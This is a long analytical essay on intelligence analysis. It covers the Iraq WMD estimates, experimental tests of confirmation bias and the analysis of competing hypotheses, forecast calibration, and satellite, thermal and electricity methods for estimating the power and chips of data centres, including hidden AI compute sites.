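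These discoveries were a good reason to put less trust in a failure to find evidence. But the agencies went further and began to treat the passing of time as a danger sign. In 1997 they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb. They had no firm evidence that Iraq had started, but said that because six years had passed since the war, they could not be certain whether it had. By 2002 analysts feared another surprise like the one in 1991. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence found a similar tendency to overreact to earlier errors.

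In the 1980s inspectors checked only the material that Iraq had declared, but from 1991 to 1998 United Nations inspectors searched much more widely. Their failure to find active programmes was therefore stronger evidence that none existed than it would have been in the 1980s, at least until they left.

### The aluminium tubes

In 2001, American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a strong aluminium alloy. The CIA decided the tubes were rotors for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were more likely to be bodies for small artillery rockets.

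Iraq already made an 81-millimetre rocket from tubes of the same alloy with exactly the same dimensions, and in 1996 it had told international inspectors that it used the alloy. The army's rocket experts still said the tubes were highly unlikely to be for rockets. They later admitted that they had not known the Iraqi rocket's dimensions, although the Department of Energy had circulated them within the government in August 2001. When a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

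Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory showed that centrifuges made from tubes of that width could enrich uranium, but poorly. Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 of these centrifuges to produce one bomb a year, and it was ordering enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Department of Energy pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run so many.

All the agencies agreed that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, and many analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) took this as a sign that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. But Iraq's rocket programme gave it a reason to order the tubes whether or not it also had a centrifuge programme. The likelihood ratio of the order was therefore close to 1.

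Analysts also treated insignificant details as evidence. The estimate cited the "high" price of up to $17.50 per tube as a sign of the order's importance, but an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise version. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. The rocket explanation did not by itself explain why Iraq was accepting lower-quality, locally made tubes while still trying to import very precise ones. The Iraq Survey Group attributed this mostly to bureaucratic confusion and engineers' fear of their superiors.

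The Department of Energy rejected the CIA's account of the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The department relied partly on reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, which turned out to be based on forged documents. One of its analysts later told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding the programme. The CIA would not have reached its conclusion without the tubes. The estimate presented the two agencies as agreeing, although each rejected the other's main reason.

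### Curveball and the tanker trucks

The biological case rested mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that Iraq made biological agents in mobile laboratories. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA passed on almost 100 reports from him, though the Germans would not let Americans question him. They said he spoke no English, but an American official who met him briefly in May 2000 found that he spoke it very well.

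The 2002 estimate attributed the mobile laboratories to multiple sources. Curveball provided a hundred reports, which could add detail to his story but could not show that he was honest. The other three sources provided one report each. The DIA had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts started using it again that July. Another retracted his story after the war.

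Satellite images from 2001 showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the trailers used. Analysts suggested that the wall was temporary and had been put up to fool the satellites. United Nations inspectors had searched for mobile laboratories for years without success, and a CIA memorandum treated their failure as a sign that the laboratories were well hidden.

In autumn 2002 a German official privately warned a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be a fabricator. Secretary of State Colin Powell nevertheless presented Curveball's claims to the United Nations on 5 February 2003. The CIA's leaders later denied having heard the warning. Investigators eventually learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995 and had been abroad during a 1998 accident he claimed to have witnessed. The CIA first questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports that May. It suspected he had lied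 to get permanent asylum.

Curveball also influenced the chemical estimate. Some analysts had begun to doubt that Iraq had much of a chemical programme, but reasoned that if it was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too.

The main evidence for renewed chemical production was a type of tanker truck that Iraq had once used to move chemical weapons. Analysts saw these trucks at ammunition depots and inferred that they were carrying chemical weapons, that so many trucks meant Iraqi forces already had the weapons, and that Iraq must therefore have resumed production. The trucks could equally have been carrying water or standing by for fires. If, for illustration, each of the three steps had an 80 per cent chance of being right given the one before, there would have been a 51 per cent chance that all three were right. The estimate gave a confident conclusion without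 conveying the doubt at each step.

Analysts also thought that truck activity had increased from March 2002. That month, the United States began taking more frequent photographs of Baghdad and suspected weapons sites, including depots it had rarely watched before, so the apparent increase could have resulted from the additional photographs.

### Was the inference unreasonable?

The political scientist Robert Jervis argues that the conclusion about Iraq was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, had hidden his programmes before and was obstructing inspectors. It was hard to see why he would endure ruinous sanctions if he had nothing to hide. Jervis thinks better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but probably would not have led them to the right answer.

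The commission agreed with much of this. It said the only sensible suspicion, given the evidence, was that Iraq still had a chemical capability. Saddam had also hidden the truth well. He wanted sanctions lifted but did not want Iran to know that he was weak, so he destroyed the weapons while letting others suspect that he still had them. Perhaps six or seven senior officials knew of his decision to halt the programmes, and his generals were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons.

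Jervis also criticises the official investigators for examining a failure without comparing it to successes. Analysts who turn out to be right also fit new reports into what they already believe, so finding this habit among the Iraq analysts does not prove that it caused their error.

His defence supports the initial suspicion much better than the confidence that followed. Plausible assumptions about Saddam could justify a high starting probability, but they could not make the tubes or Curveball's story independent confirmation. The agencies could have told policymakers that they strongly suspected Iraq, mostly because of its past behaviour, but had little new evidence.

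The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgements. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) disputed this, citing a passage in the commission's own report about two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after questioning Curveball's reliability. An agency that punishes analysts for raising doubts can become biased without any instruction from a politician.

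The war that followed killed nearly 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. How much the false alarm was to blame is disputed. Jervis, quoted in E-International Relations, thought the administration had already decided on its policy and would not have let new information change it. Even so, the intelligence helped the administration justify the war to others. The error also made American analysts more cautious about the next suspected programme, as their assessment of the Syrian reactor showed.

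### How confirmation bias enters an institution

An agency can develop confirmation bias even if each of its employees tries to be fair, and the bias can start with what the agency asks its collectors to look for. Before the Iraq war, many requests were for information that would support the prevailing view that Iraq had banned weapons. Several human sources said it had none, and one explained that Iraq would never admit this because doing so would be suicidal in the Middle East. Officers tended to treat such claims as disinformation and did not follow them up.

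Dividing the work can also leave nobody responsible for checking a source. The DIA's collectors thought they only had to pass on Curveball's reports, and analysts would judge whether to believe him. The analysts mostly judged whether the laboratories he described were technically possible. The estimate then called him "credible", which a policymaker would naturally take to mean that someone had checked him. The CIA officer who heard the German warning didn't think it very important at first, because he assumed the agency had other good sources.

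Doubts then tended to disappear as reports moved up to senior officials. The President's Daily Brief, a set of short intelligence articles, had little room for qualifications, and its headlines were sometimes more alarming than the text. Several days of articles based on one source could look like growing evidence. A senior official's questions about a subject might also prompt more articles about it, which could make the subject seem more important to other readers.

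Foreign agencies can appear to confirm a report independently when they are repeating the same source. Western services shared reports on Iraq without always identifying the source, so several governments could rely on the same person without knowing it. The commission considered this one reason the governments agreed so widely.

Finally, an agency may never examine the innocent explanation. In 12 years, American intelligence produced no paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons to escape sanctions. A senior intelligence officer told the commission it would have been very hard to publish the idea, even as an exercise in arguing the other side.

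The commission recommended setting up groups to argue against the prevailing view, but warned that they must not always argue that the threat is greater, as Team B did. It also wanted analysts to test alternative explanations for each piece of evidence as it arrived, because a review of the finished estimate may come too late.

Such testing works only if some realistic observation could change the conclusion. The CIA's nuclear analysts said they would have concluded Iraq was *not* rebuilding only if a reliable and very well-placed human source had told them so. They had no such source, so nothing they were likely to see could have changed their minds. Analysts who suspect that a data centre houses a covert AI project could set themselves an easier test by agreeing, before inspectors arrive, how far to lower their estimate if the operator's customer contracts and payment records account for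 most of its chips.

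## Experiments on how analysts judge ambiguous evidence

The Iraq investigations could not fully separate analysts' errors of reasoning from the habits of their agencies. Experiments separate the two better because the researchers choose the evidence and the participants' jobs don't depend on their answers.

In 1989 Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner gave pairs of army intelligence analysts a battlefield scenario and asked which of three routes the enemy would use to attack. The analysts then received three batches of 15 reports. In each batch, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral, so the reports gave the analysts no reason to become more certain. Their confidence tended to rise anyway, whichever route they had picked. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) recounts that the analysts usually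 recognised when a report contradicted their view but gave it less weight, and sometimes dismissed it as enemy deception.

Cheikes and colleagues looked for the same bias in 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. The participants weighed three explanations for the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa, the cause of which is still disputed: a crewman ramming the gunpowder too hard, a spark from friction, and sabotage. They read 60 pieces of evidence in four batches and divided 100 points among the explanations after each batch.

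The more points participants assigned to an explanation, the more strongly they thought the next batch of evidence supported it. The correlation was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But they mistook evidence against an explanation for evidence in its favour, or the reverse, in only 14 of 984 ratings, so the bias was almost entirely in how much weight they gave the evidence.

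An analyst who suspects a covert AI project may agree that a thermal survey showing no unusual heat is evidence against it, yet barely lower her estimate that the project exists. A supervisor who asks her only whether the survey is evidence for or against the project will not notice this bias. It would be easier to spot if she wrote down a likelihood ratio before the survey.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses, step by step

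*Analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH), the technique from the CIA's *Tradecraft Primer*, is supposed to reduce this bias. In 2004, after the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq, Congress required American agencies to use structured techniques of this kind. An early description, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". It has eight steps:

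1. List every plausible explanation.
2. List the relevant evidence, including things that are missing.
3. Draw a matrix and rate how well each item of evidence fits each explanation, for example from −2 (very inconsistent) to +2 (very consistent).
4. Remove evidence that fits every explanation equally well.
5. Add up only the *negative* ratings. The explanation with the total closest to zero is the most likely.
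6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few doubtful items.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not just the winner.
8. List future observations that would change the conclusion.

Here is an invented matrix for a suspected AI site:

| Evidence | Covert AI project | Commercial data centre | Cryptocurrency mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from about 50 megawatts of machines | +1 | +1 | +1 |
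| Supplier's records show AI chips | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Building permit names no company | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| No AI specialists have moved nearby | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total of negative ratings** | **−1** | **−1** | **−2** |

The analyst removes the first row because heat fits all three explanations. A covert project and a commercial data centre are then equally likely according to the totals.

Bayes' rule gives a very different answer. Suppose the chips rule out a cryptocurrency mine, and there are 49 commercial data centres like this for every covert project. Suppose also that a permit without a company name is four times as likely at a covert project as at a commercial data centre, and an absence of specialists is half as likely. If those two observations are independent, the odds of a covert project are 1:49 × 4 × ½, or 2:49, a probability of about 4 per cent. The two hypotheses tie under ACH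 because it has no step for the base rate.

The rule of counting only negative ratings seems to come from the idea that evidence can disprove a theory but never prove it. That idea holds for a claim like "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes. But an absence of specialists doesn't refute a covert project, and chip records can support one explanation over another without proving it.

### Tests of the technique

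Half of the participants in the USS Iowa experiment used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The correlation between participants' confidence and their next ratings was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people who had never worked as analysts, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it. Among former and current analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without it, a difference that could also be due to chance.

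The large benefit for novices rests on a comparison of seven people with five. ACH users also rated each piece of evidence as it arrived, while the others rated everything at the end, which may account for some of the difference. Paul Lehner and his co-authors published the experiment in a journal in 2008, and both supporters and critics of ACH have cited it since.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a larger experiment, with 50 British intelligence analysts who had been in the job for 14 months on average. Half, chosen at random, learned ACH in a half-day session before the test, and the rest learned it afterwards. All 50 had to decide which of four imaginary tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent) and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking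 a certain language, were in each. If the characteristics are independent, Bayes' rule makes the tribe with 30 per cent of the population the most likely, with a probability of 46 per cent.

ACH changed how the analysts worked but not how often they were right:

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how well each clue distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
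| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Scored the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The smaller totals leave out analysts whose notes did not allow a judgement. Random guessing would have produced about six correct choices in each group.

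This experiment provides little evidence on whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, because the untrained analysts showed little of it. All of them considered all four tribes, and most weighed the evidence on both sides. Only five of the 25 ACH users followed the instruction to count only negative ratings, so Dhami and colleagues tested ACH as analysts use it in practice rather than the official procedure.

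The same analysts gave a probability for each tribe. The four figures should have added up to 100 per cent, but on average they added up to 177 per cent with ACH and 154 without. A typical figure was wrong by 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, though chance could explain that gap. Random numbers would have been wrong by 33. ACH users were much better at recognising which clues were useful, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate. Their judgements of usefulness had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of it, compared with 0.17 for analysts not using ACH.

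Dhami and colleagues expect ACH to do even worse on real problems, with incomplete and sometimes deliberately misleading evidence. They may be right about the scoring, but the experiment gave everyone the four possible answers, so it could not test the first step, in which analysts have to think of the alternatives themselves. American analysts never wrote a paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons, and a blank column in a matrix might have prompted them to write one. The case for listing explanations is therefore much stronger than the case for adding up the ratings.

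*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) cites another negative result from Martha Whitesmith, who tested the version of ACH taught to British intelligence staff. Her scenario drew on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons. ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. The possibility that someone was lying had the largest effect on participants' trust in a report. Whitesmith calculated that a study of this size had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting a small benefit, so her result is good evidence only against a large one.

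### Informants of unknown reliability

Karvetski and Mandel's own experiment used evidence that was more like an intelligence report. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online, without selecting for experience as analysts, and asked them whether the suspect in each of six graffiti cases was a gang member or a street artist. Participants read a background check and the claims of two informants. One type of informant was "completely reliable", and the police could not judge the reliability of another type.

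The six cases formed three pairs, and within each pair the evidence for "gang member" and "street artist" was swapped. A consistent participant would therefore have swapped the two probabilities as well. Participants who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) deviated from this by 22 percentage points on average and the other participants by 18, a small difference of borderline statistical significance.

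ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. A claim with an even chance of being true had about 30 per cent as much effect on their ratings as a claim that was certain to be true. At that rate, three unreliable informants could almost cancel out one excellent informant. The researchers did not collect these ratings from the other group, so people who don't use ACH may make the same mistake.

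Karvetski, Mandel and Daniel Irwin found in an experiment that ACH users treated two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence. Making the overlap more obvious made the error worse. An analyst could make the same error by entering a shipping record and a newspaper story based on it in separate rows of the ACH matrix.

Both groups in the graffiti experiment were also too cautious. Their probabilities, adjusted so that each pair added up to 100 per cent, were on average 13 points away from 50. Applying Bayes' rule to the participants' own estimates of the sources' reliability gave probabilities that were on average 33 points away. People in these experiments can therefore hold too firmly to a favoured theory in one task and learn too little from good evidence in another, so a general instruction to be more sceptical would not correct both errors.

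### What worked better

Brief training in Bayesian reasoning has had better results. In an experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, Mandel asked intelligence analysts for the probabilities of two possible answers and then asked them to choose one. Before training, only 53 per cent consistently chose the answer they had rated as more probable across eight problems, compared with 83 per cent afterwards. The training used diagrams that divide a whole number of cases into branches, much as 1,000 industrial sites could be divided into those that would receive a cooling delivery and those that would not. The experiment measured whether analysts' choices matched their own probability estimates, which could still be wrong.

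Another approach is to correct the probabilities after analysts have given them. In the experiment with the four tribes, the researchers replaced each analyst's figures with the closest set that added up to 100 per cent. If someone gives three explanations probabilities of 40, 50 and 40 per cent, the total is 30 points too high, so the correction subtracts 10 from each, leaving 30, 40 and 30. In the experiment, this correction reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the corrected figures of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, and averaging those of just two or three analysts achieved most of that gain.

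Averaging reduced the error of random numbers about as much as it reduced the error of the analysts' estimates, because it pulls extreme figures towards the middle whatever their source. But this doesn't explain all of the improvement, since larger groups of analysts also got better at ranking the tribes from most to least likely, while larger sets of random numbers did not.

The correction could do harm when one explanation is rare. Suppose an analyst gives a covert AI project 5 per cent, a commercial data centre 95 and a cryptocurrency mine 30. The closest set that adds up to 100 is 0, 82.5 and 17.5, which removes the covert project from consideration. Dividing each figure by the total is safer in a search for covert projects, because it would leave the covert project at almost 4 per cent.

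Dhami and colleagues recommend several other methods with better experimental support than ACH. In a 1984 study by Lord, Lepper and Preston, people discounted unwelcome evidence less after imagining how they would have reacted if it had pointed the other way. An analyst who doubts a thermal survey that found no heat could apply this method by asking whether she would have questioned the camera's accuracy if it had found heat. In a 2015 study by Morewedge and colleagues, one session of a video game that gave players feedback on their biases reduced confirmation bias for at least two months.

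The largest tests of training come from forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent over four years of tournaments. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers 743 forecasters and 199 events, also links accuracy to training in probability and to working in teams. These gains are modest but require little training, and they were measured on predictions of real events, whereas the tests of ACH used invented cases or a past explosion.

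### The record of Canadian forecasts

The best field evidence comes from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which checked 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian government intelligence unit made between March 2005 and December 2011. A typical forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Experts on each subject then recorded what had happened.

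*Discrimination* is how well forecasters separate events that happen from events that don't. In 94 per cent of their forecasts, the Canadian analysts gave a probability above 50 per cent to an event that happened or below 50 per cent to one that didn't. Their probabilities explained 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 per cent for the best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's study of political experts. Senior analysts did somewhat better than junior ones.

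Probabilities are well *calibrated* if events rated at 75 per cent happen about 75 per cent of the time. The Canadian probabilities differed from the frequencies by about 12.7 percentage points, mostly because the analysts were *underconfident*. Their probabilities were too close to 50 per cent, especially for difficult questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. This fits the caution seen in the graffiti experiment, though analysts also have good reason to hedge if they expect criticism for confident errors.

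Mandel and Barnes found that a simple formula removed most of the underconfidence:

corrected odds = (original odds)^2.2

The formula changes a forecast of 75 per cent, or odds of 3 to 1, to odds of about 11 to 1, or 92 per cent. It reduced the typical gap from 12.7 points to 4.2. However, the researchers chose the exponent to fit these same forecasts, so the formula might work less well on new ones.

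The study left out about a fifth of the forecasts with numerical probabilities because they had no clear outcome, and about 16 per cent of all forecasts because they used words such as "might" that were too vague to convert into numbers. The results remained good when Mandel and Barnes put in rough values for either group. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 could be scored, and again found good calibration with underconfidence. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* found reasonable calibration in ten publicly available reports, including the key judgements of two American National Intelligence Estimates.

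### Why a good record may not help with hidden projects

The events that the Canadian analysts forecast happened either about 40 or about 60 per cent of the time, judging by the variation in outcomes that Mandel and Barnes report (0.24). Their main results do not state the base rate. Covert AI projects are presumably far rarer among the sites an observer might examine, so someone who judges well when either outcome is about equally likely may still do badly when almost none of the sites has a covert project.

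The unit's probability scale was also too coarse for rare projects. It had no value between 0 and 10 per cent, so an analyst could not have distinguished a 2 per cent chance of a covert project from a 6 per cent chance. The correction for underconfidence would make this worse, because it turns 10 per cent into 0.8 per cent, and the simplified version that Mandel and Barnes designed for the unit's scale turns it into zero. A government that applied the correction to warnings about covert projects could dismiss almost all of them.

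Analysts looking for covert AI sites may also get less feedback than the Canadian forecasters did. Most of the Canadian forecasts concerned events within about a year, and someone could usually find out whether the event had happened. An analyst who wrongly clears a covert AI site may never learn of her mistake, but a false alarm that leads to an inspection will quickly embarrass her. If she learns only from the errors she hears about, she will become steadily more reluctant to raise an alarm.

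An analyst would learn slowly even if she got complete feedback on her estimates. Suppose she gives each of 100 sites a 2 per cent chance of containing a covert project, and inspectors later open all of them. If she is right, they should find about two projects. But if the true rate is 4 per cent, they will still find two or fewer about 23 per cent of the time, so she could easily fail to learn from 100 inspections that the true rate was double her estimate.

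According to Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, most intelligence organisations don't track the accuracy of their forecasts. Agencies that watch AI could start with questions whose answers will become known, such as how many megawatts a lawful but secretive developer will have running by a given date, or which company is behind an anonymous building permit. Scoring these forecasts would show which analysts read construction and purchasing evidence well. It would show much less about how they handle deception, since a company that keeps its plans private is rarely trying to convince anyone that its data centre is something else.

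## Finding data centres by imagery, heat and electricity

Analysts can estimate how much power a secretive developer's data centre uses by counting the cooling fans on its roof. Most AI data centres give off so much heat that the cooling equipment sits outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI says his team often knows little about a site's power at first, so it looks at the cooling. The team can then use its power estimate to work out the site's approximate computing capacity and cost.

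### Finding the building

Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data centre from a tip. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked through satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data centre in Indiana, which is how the researchers recognised them. This method would work less well for a covert project, since no newspaper would name the county and there might be no earlier building to compare it with.

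Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent enough to show when builders clear land and put on roofs, but they are far too coarse to count cooling fans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the resolution needed to identify a data centre's main features at 50 centimetres per pixel, and at finer than 30 for the small fans on some cooling units. Warehouses can be just as big, but it excludes them because they have only trucks and loading areas around their edges. Other clues vary by country. Substations, for example, are usually outdoors in the United States but may be indoors in China and the United Arab Emirates.

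Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At $15, imaging all of China once would cost about $144 million, and someone would then have to examine the images. Governments with their own satellites don't pay these prices, but they still have to decide where to look.

Epoch AI's public map covered an estimated 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity when it launched in November 2025, and it covers 46 per cent now. The increase presumably came from more searching and more construction, not from developers who stopped hiding their data centres.

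### From fans to chips

Once Epoch's researchers have a sharp image, they identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and measure the fans. They have compared these features with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which lets them estimate how much heat each unit can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water capacity, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

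The next step is to work out the *IT power*, the power available to the computers themselves:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for the heat that the cooling also removes from lights and power supplies. Epoch estimates the whole facility's power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others.

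The last step converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

For many servers, Epoch multiplies the AI chips' power draw by 1.74 to account for the electricity used by memory, ordinary processors and networking. If each chip draws 1 kilowatt, a site with 100 megawatts of IT power can therefore supply about 57,000 chips.

The cooling estimate could in theory be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because the same unit removes more or less heat depending on how its operator runs it. But in practice, where Epoch had another figure to compare, its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. Epoch expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80 per cent of the time. However, it adjusted the model to fit some of those comparisons, so the model may be less accurate for an unfamiliar design.

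In one serious error, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed because the building was far too small for that much power. If the estimate had been off by only half, it might have looked plausible.

A standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors, without obvious fans outside, which are the feature analysts rely on most. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

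Combining several sources reduces the uncertainty. Epoch had six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. The estimates included direct reports of the site's power as well as calculations from cooling equipment and chips, but an observer of a covert project might have only the cooling equipment to work from.

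In 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about the number, type or power use of the chips in a building. The Federation of American Scientists has replied that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch's results support this claim for power, but its chip counts depend heavily on sales records and company statements.

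### Huawei's campus at Horinger

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies this method to a campus in Inner Mongolia. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has built nearly identical three-storey buildings in three zones there. The buildings in the North zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably don't house powerful AI chips and left them out. Four buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling equipment, enough for an estimated 286 megawatts of IT power.

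Cooling equipment on a roof may be idle, so the researchers also looked for signs of activity. In one image, what looks like water vapour hangs above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite records each colour. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) adds that cars were parked outside one building by May 2026. Three of the four buildings appear to be running, and Epoch expects the fourth to start in December.

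The estimate becomes less certain as it moves from the roof to the chips:

| Step | Estimate | Basis | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of four buildings | 286 MW of IT power | Cooling equipment in satellite images | Usually within a factor of 1.4 |
| Power of the three running buildings | 170 MW | Signs of activity, and a report that about 76% of racks in the district are occupied | Huawei's buildings may be fuller or emptier than the district |
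| Chips | About 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | Huawei's estimated chip sales, with a four-month delay before use | Nobody can see the chips in the images |
| Computing capacity | 81,000 H100e | Huawei's disclosures about performance | 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 |

The top of the final range is almost four times the bottom, but the estimate is still precise enough for some comparisons. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger, and the gap would remain large at any value in the range.

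The estimate of computing capacity depends heavily on the type of chip. If the three buildings had the same ratio of computing to power as OpenAI's fleet, they would hold about 150,000 H100e, more than the top of Epoch's range. Huawei has an obvious reason to use its own chips, and Cottier and Bye checked that it had sold enough of them. By August 2026, Horinger would have used about 11 per cent of the 910Cs sold by the end of March. At an anonymous site, analysts would not know which company's chip sales to check.

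Horinger was also easy to find because Huawei's documents describe its servers there as equipment for large AI models, and a local government announced the completion of a building. The study is good evidence that analysts can measure a known site, but it did not test whether they could find a hidden one.

### What heat can add

Thermal cameras help show whether a data centre is running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey at the Vineland data centre of a building planned for 50 megawatts, with a reported start date of October 2025. Cooling units covered the roof, but all of them were cold, so the building was not yet running. Counting the units alone would have overstated the capacity in use. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, but the test is simple, since a working data centre of that size could hardly have a cold roof.

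Drones need access to the airspace above a site, which a foreign government can refuse. Satellites don't, but their thermal images are much coarser. SatVu (2025), which sells such images, released one of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. The image is too coarse for counting fans, but it shows heat in the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards, according to *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026).

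The machines in Rockdale were producing bitcoin, and nothing about their heat distinguishes them from AI chips.

### Flat electricity use

Most offices and shops use much more electricity by day than by night. AI data centres use a lot day and night, because their owners have paid too much for the chips to leave them idle. Searching electricity records for a large, steady load therefore rules out many ordinary buildings.

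They leave plenty of others. A cryptocurrency mine earns money only while its machines are running. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories run continuous processes, and cold stores have to stay cold overnight. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an official US count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or 75 megawatts each on average. Some reach 500 megawatts, far more than the three running buildings at Horinger. The paper also cites an estimate, probably too low, that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts.

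Foreign observers also need the electricity company's cooperation, or a way to get its records without asking. Even complete records wouldn't show a site that generates its own power. Lawful developers sometimes do this too, as xAI did when it at first powered Colossus 2 with gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. A large site with no matching grid connection is therefore worth asking about, but it isn't strong evidence of concealment.

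*How to Catch a GPU* describes imagery and electricity records as independent channels. This is true in the sense that a building that looks ordinary in imagery may still use a suspicious amount of power. But a bitcoin mine whose fans make it look like an AI site in imagery will usually look like one in electricity records too, so the second match adds little evidence that the site is used for AI.

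### How small a site can be

Joshua Clymer's data centre classifier, released in 2025, automatically searches satellite images for data centres. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, it recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the two smallest was a university's cluster. The sample included nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier's real size limit could be anywhere in that range.

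The paper does not give the number of larger sites, which is needed to judge the perfect score. If there were 20, a program that misses one large site in ten would still find all of them about 12 per cent of the time. The paper also omits the false-positive rate, the share of ordinary buildings that the program wrongly flags. Without that figure, a government could not predict whether a nationwide search would produce a short list of buildings or a list that included thousands of factories.

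A program that never mistook a factory for a data centre would still find mostly lawful sites. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 data centres in China, with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts. Published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15, so an observer can't identify undeclared sites by subtracting the known ones from the total.

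Clymer's results fit the way cooling equipment changes with size. *How to Catch a GPU* works through this change, assuming that nobody is trying to hide the site:

| Computing capacity | Power | Typical cooling | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | About 100 MW | Large arrays of cooling towers or chillers | Large cloud data centres and cryptocurrency mines |
| 10,000 H100e | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | Few buildings as small as this one |
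| 1,000 H100e | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A large share of commercial buildings |

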